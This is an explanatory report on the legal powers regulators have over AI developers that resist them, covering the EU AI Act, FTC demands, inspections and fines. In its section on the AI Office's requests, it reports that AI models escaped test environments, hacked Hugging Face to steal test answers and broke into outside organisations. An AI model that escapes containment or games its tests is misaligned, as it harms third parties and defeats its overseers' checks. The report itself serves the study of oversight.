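# Statutory enforcement powers over AI developers that resist regulation

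## How a firm can resist a regulator, and what makes a power binding

Statutory enforcement powers are the means that a law gives a public body to make companies comply with it. They include demanding documents, imposing fines, ordering a product off the market and taking away a permission to operate. A regulator is a public body that holds such powers over an industry. In artificial intelligence, the companies concerned are mainly developers, the firms that train AI models and decide how to release them, and especially the few that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most firms follow most rules without being forced to. Enforcement powers matter when a firm understands what the regulator wants but does not want to do it.

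Suppose a developer has put a new model on sale, and government testers find that it gives an amateur real help in breaking into a power grid's control systems. The regulator writes to the company asking it to withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem. The company refuses, saying that the tests were unrealistic and that its rivals sell equally capable models.

If a regulator's letter is only a request, the company can refuse without breaking any rule. The regulator may be able to do no more than publish its findings and hope that customers or newspapers take them up. A statute can make the refusal unlawful. It sets out which official decides and on what grounds, attaches a consequence to disobedience, and lets the regulator go to court, where a judge can put the force of the state behind the decision. The statute also limits the regulator, because a company can challenge an order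 that goes beyond the grounds in the law or skips a step in the procedure. Much resistance takes this form.

Voluntary commitments and testing agreements cannot hold a company that resists regulation, because they depend on its consent, which it can withdraw when testers find something that would cost it money. Britain's AI Security Institute runs one of the most developed government testing programmes, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that it tests the models companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also depend on voluntary access, and evaluators complain that they get days with a model when they need weeks. A Canadian expert told the same researchers that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier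 developers have not signed it. A written contract helps a little, but it binds a company only to what the company agreed to, and few companies will agree to let a tester take their product off the market. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judged in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models.

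### Five ways out

A firm can escape a legal duty in five ways, and one can test any enforcement power by asking which of them it leaves open.

- A firm can refuse. Regulators described to Braithwaite, as Ayres and Braithwaite report in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), nursing-home owners who so resented government instructions that they let themselves go out of business.
- A firm can conceal. Britain's fishing quotas relied heavily on boats reporting their own catches, and Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, describe extensive under-reporting.
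- A firm can delay. It opens talks about how to comply, and puts off the cost of complying for as long as the talks last.
- A firm can pay. Where courts set low fines, a calculating operator counts the fine as an expense and carries on.
- A firm can leave. It closes its office in the country and serves customers there from abroad, or gives up those customers and runs the same model elsewhere.

Firms can combine these tactics. A developer might appeal for a year, disclose little during that time about how its own staff use the model, and pay the fine at the end. Delay probably helps a firm more in AI than in most industries, because a model may be near the end of its commercial life by the time an appeal is over. For most governments, the developer is also based abroad. None of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied hosts a frontier developer.

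### Whose act produces the effect

How easily a firm escapes depends a great deal on who has to do something before the power has its effect.

Enforcement often depends on the firm to carry out the regulator's order. An administrative order is a binding command that a regulator issues without first going to court. If the regulator in the invented dispute orders the model off the market, somebody at the developer still has to switch it off. Firms usually comply. In June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, the company shut off access for all customers, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But if a developer ignores such an order, its model keeps running. The regulator can add a civil penalty, a sum of money that a firm must pay for breaking a rule, even without a criminal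 conviction. The penalty makes refusal more expensive, but the firm can still refuse.

A licence is a permission that a firm needs to carry out an activity lawfully, and the regulator can refuse, limit, suspend or revoke it. Suppose the developer had needed a licence to sell the model, and the licence expired on 1 March. From that date, selling the model would be unlawful until the regulator granted a new licence, whatever the developer did. Delay would then hurt the developer, because it could not lawfully sell the model while it waited, whereas a developer that disputes an order can keep selling until the dispute is resolved. The developer would also have a reason to hand over its test results, because the regulator could decline to decide without them.

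A court can act against a firm without the firm's cooperation. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Like the regulator's own order, it initially relies on the developer to comply, but disobeying it is contempt of court. Depending on the country and the case, a court can then impose fines, jail individuals such as a disobedient director, have officials seize money from the company's accounts, or put somebody else in charge of the business.

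Finally, a third party may carry out the act. Most firms depend on others for computers, network connections and payments, and a law can let the regulator or a court order a supplier to cut the firm off. If the developer rents its machines from a cloud provider and the provider disconnects them, the model becomes unavailable. The provider has its own business to protect and less reason than the developer to fight the order.

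An act that a regulator, court or supplier carries out itself is harder to avoid than a command to the firm, because it takes effect even if the developer does nothing. Each kind of act still has gaps. Revoking a licence makes trading unlawful but does not shut down the servers, so a firm willing to break the law can carry on until somebody stops it. A court may have no power over people and money abroad. A supplier's refusal has little effect on a developer with its own data centres, and even less once others have copies of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The firm can also ask a court for a stay, which pauses an order while it is challenged, and a judge may pause a licence revocation or a disconnection as readily as a command to the firm.

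### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of enforcement holds that severe powers are most effective when officials hardly ever use them, which suggests that regulators should use these powers rarely.

Ayres and Braithwaite were responding to a long dispute between people who thought companies obey only under threat and people who trusted persuasion. Firms that weigh compliance against profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that mostly punishes loses the good will of firms that meant to comply, and it spends its budget on litigation. Their answer drew on John Scholz's model of regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each is tempted to cheat. When the game repeats, tit for tat is a strong strategy. A player using it cooperates until the other side cheats, retaliates at once, and cooperates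 again as soon as the other side does.

The enforcement pyramid turns this into a series of steps. In the book's example, the regulator starts by persuading. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, then prosecutes. After that it temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the licence, and at the top it revokes the licence permanently. The width of each layer shows its share of enforcement activity, nearly all of which happens at the base.

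A severe sanction held in reserve can affect a regulator's first conversations with a firm, because the firm can see where continued refusal leads. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a rational firm may resist even a rule that is cheap to follow, since bargaining postpones the cost and may win concessions. Penalties that rise with each refusal remove that gain. Intermediate penalties matter too. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over a modest breach, so a very harsh law can produce weak enforcement.

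Ayres and Braithwaite also separate sanctions that deter from sanctions that incapacitate. A fine deters by making a breach expensive, but it relies on the firm to respond to that expense. Revoking a licence, or moving residents out of a bad nursing home, removes the opportunity to reoffend. They wanted incapacitating sanctions for firms that do not respond rationally to costs. Such sanctions are also useful against a very rich firm that rationally decides the fine is worth paying.

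The evidence for the theory in the 1992 book is only suggestive. A study of ninety-six Australian regulators had found a group of agencies with enormous powers that they never or hardly ever used. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, for example, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. These agencies also rarely prosecuted anyone. The authors called them "benign big guns", but conceded that the data could not show whether they achieved their goals better than other agencies. A regulator that was too timid to act, or too close to its industry, would also be likely to leave its powers unused. A more recent case, from the United Arab Emirates, fits the theory better. The central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is formally advice, but experts who checked the findings of Schwab and colleagues pointed out that it works as binding law, because a bank that ignores it risks losing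 its licence.

Baldwin and Black collected several objections to the pyramid, of which the most important for frontier AI is that climbing step by step takes time. Where a failure could be catastrophic, the regulator may have to go straight to the upper layers. Those layers may be missing or unusable. Richard Macrory's 2006 review of British penalties found many areas in which the regulator had no severe sanction in reserve. Elsewhere the sanction was too severe to use, as with revoking a major utility's licence, so the threat of it was not credible. An agency may also lack the evidence or political support to climb at all.

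In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, Braithwaite (2005) had already described starting with dialogue as a presumption that a regulator can override for compelling reasons. He keeps that presumption even for nuclear plant safety, but adds that a company whose management is not up to running a plant must lose its licence. This answers the objection about sequence fairly well, but it doesn't solve the problem of a missing top layer, since a regulator can skip to the top only if the legislature has already put a usable power there. The 1992 book's remedy for sanctions too drastic to use was to add more steps in between, which helps more with ordinary breaches than with an emergency.

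Ayres and Braithwaite admit that starting with persuasion will fail against a firm that cares only about profit and deals with the regulator only once, because the regulator has no later chance to retaliate. A developer deals with its regulator many times, so their theory mostly applies. But publishing a model's weights is close to a one-time encounter, because no later penalty can recall the copies.

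### Who holds powers over AI developers

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues outlined what the stronger enforcement powers over AI developers might be. A supervisory authority could publish the names of firms that broke the rules, fine them, and in serious cases bar them from the market. Governments could also require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, though the paper proposed licensing only for the highest-risk activities where other approaches looked inadequate. It left open which agency should hold these powers.

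A survey by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how far governments outside the United States and China have established such powers. It covers nineteen countries and the European Union, which it calls AI middle powers, meaning places that have no frontier developer but have some influence as markets or rule-makers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction for laws, guidance, strategies and bills aimed at general-purpose AI. They applied an eight-step relevance test to every candidate document, and 101 passed. They then divided these into individual provisions, normally with one record per section.

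The researchers sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (with the monitoring that goes with a ban), and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded, among other things, who bears the duty and whether it is in binding law. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. AI tools helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction, by interview for three and in writing for the rest.

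The search turned up 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 percent, are in binding law. Evaluation shows the gap most clearly. Of 136 provisions on testing and verifying models, six are binding, and only two of those put a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract credits only the EU with such a duty, which does not fit its own detailed count.)

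Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI. Only the EU's body, the AI Office, can act on what it finds, by supervising general-purpose models after release and fining their developers. The institutes of Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, India, Australia and others can measure a model and publish the result, but they cannot make a developer change anything. The researchers also counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Thirty-one of these were set up specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

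These figures describe powers on paper, since the survey did not examine whether any authority uses its powers or has the staff to do so. It also left out defence and national-security law, where a government may keep some of its strongest tools. The authors chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not generalise to the rest of the world. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI law, which helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. The finding about evaluation bodies is less affected by this, because it depends on whether an institute has legal powers and hardly at all on how one defines general-purpose AI.

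Nearly half of the 144 bodies in these countries have some enforcement power, but they are mostly older regulators, such as financial supervisors and data protection authorities, whose powers cover the firms they already oversaw. If a testing institute in one of these countries found the fault in the invented dispute, the financial supervisor could probably tell banks to stop using the model. In most of the twenty countries, however, neither body could order the developer to withdraw it.

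## Getting information from a firm that refuses to give it

Almost every other power a regulator has depends on information that the firm holds. In the invented dispute over the power grid, the government testers' finding would not be enough to justify keeping the model off the market. The regulator would also need to know what the company's own tests had shown, whether its proposed fix works and which customers already had access. To fine the company, it would have to prove a breach, and a judge would want evidence before enforcing an order. The training records, test results, usage logs and staff messages that could settle these points are on the company's computers. A firm that can withhold them has a good chance of escaping every later sanction.

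### From a request to a search warrant

Most legal systems arrange this power in steps, and British financial regulation has a fairly complete set. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 covers banks, insurers and investment firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is one of its two main enforcers. Officials usually ask for the information first. If that fails, section 165 lets them send a written notice requiring the firm to produce particular documents or answers by a deadline. If the firm ignores the notice, the regulator can report the refusal to a court, which can treat it as contempt. Anybody who knowingly gives a false answer, or destroys documents that an investigation is likely to need, commits a crime under section 177 and can be imprisoned for up to two years.

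All of these steps need the firm to hand something over, but section 176 lets a magistrate issue a warrant for the police to enter the firm's premises, search them and take documents. The magistrate can do so even if the regulator has sent no notice, provided there is good reason to think that a notice would lead the firm to remove or destroy the evidence. However, a search of an AI developer's office may turn up little more than laptops that connect to data centres in another country.

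A penalty for false answers deters a firm only if someone is likely to discover them. In 2014, Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission then established that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million. Officials learned of the problem because Facebook put the feature into its product. A developer that gave a misleading answer about a model it never released might not expose the falsehood in this way.

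### Resident inspectors, surprise visits and outside reviewers

Some regulators avoid depending on the firm's answers by putting people inside it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant, normally at least two to a site. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. A resident inspector can read the control-room logs, sit in on the daily planning meeting and notice that a repair keeps slipping, without having to know which document to ask for.

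Like the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, work permanently inside the largest of those banks. They have statutory power to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the banks fund the agency through fees. Permanent presence does not guarantee that anyone acts on what the examiners see. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough. Inspectors who work beside the same people for years may also grow too sympathetic to them, so the NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant.

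The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 gives US inspectors an unusually strong power to enter mines. They must visit each underground mine at least four times a year and each surface mine at least twice. They need no warrant and give no notice, and it is a crime to warn a mine that they are coming. In 1978 the president of a Wisconsin quarrying company stopped an inspection and demanded a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), partly because it does not let inspectors force their way in. If a mine refuses entry, the government has to ask a court for an injunction.

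Guards at the gate can also spoil a surprise inspection by warning staff inside. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, federal investigators found that guards there had routinely radioed ahead when inspectors arrived, and that the company had recorded hazards in internal books that it withheld from inspectors.

An American law that let officials inspect AI developers without a warrant, as they inspect mines, would face a constitutional challenge. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated enough to inspect without a warrant: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress could require inspectors to get a warrant first, which would probably delay inspections without preventing them.

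An agency may also lack staff who understand what they would be inspecting. Section 166 of the British Act deals with this by letting the regulator require a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either approves the reviewer or appoints one itself, and the firm under review pays. That firm and its contractors have a legal duty to help the reviewer, which the regulator can enforce by injunction. This arrangement seems well suited to AI, where people who can test a frontier model are scarce and expensive. But a reviewer that hopes for other work from the industry has a reason to be lenient, and the reviews can be slow. The FCA commissioned one in 2014 on how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and received the final report in September 2016.

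### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains parts of each of these designs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which the Act calls "providers", through its AI Office. The developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

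Article 91 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that the Act already requires a provider to keep, and any further information needed to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over facts and documents but need not admit to an infringement, and this limit probably applies to Article 91 requests too.

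Before the AI Office requests information, it may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and formal powers as a tool for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue is the bottom layer of the enforcement pyramid, and a resisting firm can use it to delay because Article 91 sets no time limit on it. The Office can prevent this by skipping the dialogue, which is optional.

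Article 92 lets the AI Office examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and in that case it does not have to request documents first. The Office must consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission may ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send a model questions and receive its answers, or through other technical means, including the source code.

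A developer that gave the regulator only API access could still hide a good deal. It could supply a version with extra safeguards, slow the connection until large-scale testing became impractical, or monitor the testers' questions to work out what they were looking for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, addresses each of these. The Commission can ask for the model weights, access to the machines that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also set minimum speeds and require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. When it judges whether an outside expert is independent, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous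 twelve months. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page in a guide to the law by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

On paper, employee-level access comes close to what a nuclear inspector has, but the provider has to grant it each time. Neither article lets officials enter a company's buildings, stay on site, or connect themselves to its servers. A provider that refuses access faces a fine, which it can choose to pay instead of complying. The Commission does reserve the right to interview company staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report.

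### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used Article 91 within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests had gone out that week. Some accounts give a later date because they use the date of the Commission's public confirmation, which TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives as 1 September.

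In its requests, the Commission required more than thirty companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission sent questions about safety to a smaller number of companies, which she did not name. It asked how they protect their models against theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said some providers received no request because the Office had already been in close dialogue with them.

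The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the word "simple" may matter legally. Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. The AI Act does not clearly make this distinction. Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply" the information, and the Future of Life Institute lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine. But Article 91 requires the letter to warn only of fines for bad answers, and Euractiv reported that the Commission would send a second request if a company did not respond, after which the company would risk a fine for not responding. If the Office does this, a company that ignores the first letter gains time at little risk, and may even be safer than one that sends an incomplete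 reply.

Two incidents that summer led to a more serious test. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. In October the AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them further questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

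By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the investigation still relied on what the two companies had chosen to disclose in writing.

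The Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models employed 36 when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 staff, though the two figures may overlap. By comparison, the NRC needs more than a hundred resident inspectors to keep two at each American nuclear site. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Next Web also reported that before August the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office can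 now demand that access, but it still needs enough skilled staff to use it.

### The US Federal Trade Commission's demands

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an older regulator with a general remit to police unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone furthest in demanding information from AI developers. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, each more than fifty pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, which described them as part of an inquiry that began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Twelve days after the first demands, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives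 and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

A civil investigative demand is a subpoena that the FTC issues itself, before suing anybody. Under section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the demand can require a company to produce documents and physical objects, answer written questions and send people to testify under oath. Unlike Article 92, it does not oblige the company to let government testers run experiments on a model. The demand must also be part of an investigation within the FTC's remit. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers is not obviously a consumer protection matter, so the FTC would have to connect the incidents to, for example, what the developers told customers about safety.

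A company that objects must first discuss its objections with FTC staff. It can then petition the agency to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within twenty days of receiving it. The petition suspends the deadline for the parts in dispute. The FTC's commissioners rule on the petition themselves. If they reject it and the company still refuses to comply, they cannot fine the company for refusing and must ask a federal district court to order compliance. The company can be held in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

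Congress gave this last step to the courts so that a judge would review a demand before anyone was penalized for resisting it. The review is usually light. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have enforced an agency's demand if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need evidence that the company has broken the law. A company is therefore unlikely to defeat a well-drafted demand outright, but it can delay its answer through the petition, the court case and an appeal.

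Courts rarely let a company challenge an FTC demand for information before the agency tries to enforce it. In August 2025, however, a federal judge blocked a demand sent to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, finding that the FTC was probably retaliating against the group for its speech. A developer that could show the FTC had political motives might try the same argument. Curi reported that Anthropic has already warned investors it expects disproportionate government scrutiny.

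### Models that never leave the company

These powers work best on a model the regulator knows about. When a developer uses a model only internally, for example to write software or help design the next model, outsiders have very little evidence about it. No customers can report strange behaviour, and independent testers cannot buy access. Electricity use may show that a data centre is busy, but not what it is computing. An inspector on site would have to learn that the model existed, then find out which staff used it, for what, and with which safeguards switched off.

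The AI Act may not cover an unreleased model. It applies to a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, as the Future of Life Institute explains, and it exempts research. After the summer's hacks, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but that legal experts doubted the Act extends that far. A developer resisting an Article 91 request about an unreleased model would probably argue first that the Act does not apply to it.

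Mandatory incident reporting lets a regulator learn of events it would not know to ask about. US nuclear plants must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice that most of them have signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, is unusual in directly addressing developers' internal use of their models. The largest developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. According to Curi, a new federal task force on superintelligence, co-chaired by the FTC's chairman, announced in October 2026 that AI companies must report incidents immediately. Such an announcement binds companies only as far as a statute supports it.

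Incident reports come from the firm, so they contain only what it has noticed and decided to disclose. After the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, so his complaint may be about when officials were told, or which ones. If frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a developer could also report honestly and still omit incidents it failed to detect.

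A reporting duty makes hiding an incident a separate offence, which can be easier to prove than the underlying fault. Even without such a duty, hiding an incident from an open investigation can be a crime. In 2016 hackers stole data on tens of millions of Uber's users while the FTC was already investigating the company's security. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. The FTC learned of the theft a year later, when Uber disclosed it under a new chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation.

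An employee who knew of a concealed incident could have told the regulator much sooner. The AI Office launched a confidential tool for such reports when its powers began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A tip seldom proves a breach, but officials can use it to name a specific model, test or message in a request, which makes an evasive answer riskier for the company. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. However, most people who know what a frontier developer does internally work in the United States, where an EU rule against retaliation is hard to enforce. A report would also reduce the value of any shares they own in the company. So few people may know about the most sensitive internal projects that the company could easily guess who had talked.

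## Fines and daily penalties

Once a regulator can prove a breach, it most often imposes a fine. A fine does not interrupt service to customers, and the regulator needs few staff to collect one from a solvent domestic company.

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when fines work in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a fine deters a company that weighs costs against benefits if

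p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company ends up paying, F is the size of the fine and G is what the company gains from the breach. Suppose the developer in the power-grid dispute expects to make $600 million in profit by keeping its model on sale while it argues. If it has an even chance of having to pay, a fine of $1 billion costs it $500 million on average, so it keeps selling. The fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion to change its mind.

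The fine must be much larger when breaches are hard to detect. If only one in twenty unlawful internal uses of a model were detected, the fine would have to be more than twenty times the gain to deter them. Becker concluded that a government can save money on detection by raising fines, because larger fines cost it almost nothing extra.

Delay weakens a fine too. If the company pays t years after the breach, and can earn a return of r a year on the money in the meantime, the condition becomes

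p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t > G

At 10 percent a year, a three-year delay raises the fine needed in the example from $1.2 billion to about $1.6 billion. Delays of this length are realistic. In December 2023 the European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

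The company's gain from the breach, G, grows for as long as the breach continues. A single fine has a maximum, so a company that has already earned more than the maximum loses nothing further by carrying on for another month. A daily penalty increases the total for each day the breach continues, so the company has to weigh each further day's profit against a further day's penalty.

Regulators can only estimate G, because a breach may give a frontier developer a lead over its rivals, or experience that improves its next model, and neither appears in its sales figures. Bad publicity makes a breach less attractive even if the fine stays the same.

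### Harms larger than the company

A fine cannot take more than the company owns. Lawyers call a defendant with too little money to be worth suing "judgment proof." In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company that might cause more harm than it could pay for takes too little care and runs too many risks, because the most it can lose is its own assets.

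Suppose a developer owns $10 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $500 million would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying for society because it prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. But the company's expected loss is only 1 percent of the $10 billion it owns, or $100 million, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Raising the fine for causing the disaster from $10 billion to $100 billion would not change that, because the company cannot pay more than it owns.

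In the United States the state might not collect even the $10 billion, because most penalties rank behind ordinary creditors' claims when a bankrupt company is liquidated. Frontier developers have large creditors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing.

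Shavell found that the problem shrinks when a company is liable only if it was careless, because taking care then frees it from liability. The same reasoning favours fining a company for a missing safeguard before anything goes wrong. In the example, a guaranteed fine of $1 billion for leaving out the safeguard is within the company's means and costs more than the safeguard. But the regulator has to know in advance which safeguard is necessary, and notice that it is missing. Governments can also make companies insure themselves. The owner of a US nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private liability insurance and contribute to an industry-wide pool if an accident costs more. This arrangement compensates victims and gives the insurer a reason to check on the plant.

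### What current AI laws provide

The EU and three American states have enacted fines for frontier developers. Under all four laws, the fines apply to breaches of duty, such as failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident, whether or not anyone was harmed.

| Law | Highest fine | Daily penalty | Who imposes it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
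| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None | Court, in a case brought by the attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000, only for a missing or false disclosure statement | Court, in a case brought by the attorney general; a state office for the daily penalty | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000, only for a missing or false disclosure statement | Court, in a case brought by the attorney general; a state agency for the daily penalty | 1 January 2027 |

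The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, gives the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules, refusing or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Christoph reported a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. He may have taken those figures from Article 99, which applies them to false answers to national authorities. With a lower tier, a developer holding damaging test results could have cut its maximum fine by two-thirds by refusing to hand them over.

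Article 101 does not appear to allow daily penalties. It lists what the Commission must consider when it fixes a "fine or periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a daily penalty, but the sentence that grants the power mentions only fines. The Commission's July 2026 procedural regulation also mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits, but does not create a power to impose them. The DSA, by contrast, expressly lets the Commission charge a platform up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. EU courts expect a penalty to have a clear basis in legislation, so they would probably annul a daily penalty on a model provider if it were challenged. The Commission can take the length of a breach into account when it sets a fine, but a single fine cannot exceed the ceiling, however long the breach lasted. It might also fine a developer again for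 refusing a new request.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It sends the provider preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the breach to act, and each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The period pauses while a case is before the EU's courts, so a developer cannot escape a fine by litigating until it expires. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

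The American fines are much smaller. California's clause allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The clauses in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* use similar wording but triple the maximum for later violations. None of the three clauses specifies whether a breach lasting a hundred days counts as one violation or a hundred. Illinois gives developers an extra year before they must publish a safety framework and commission audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

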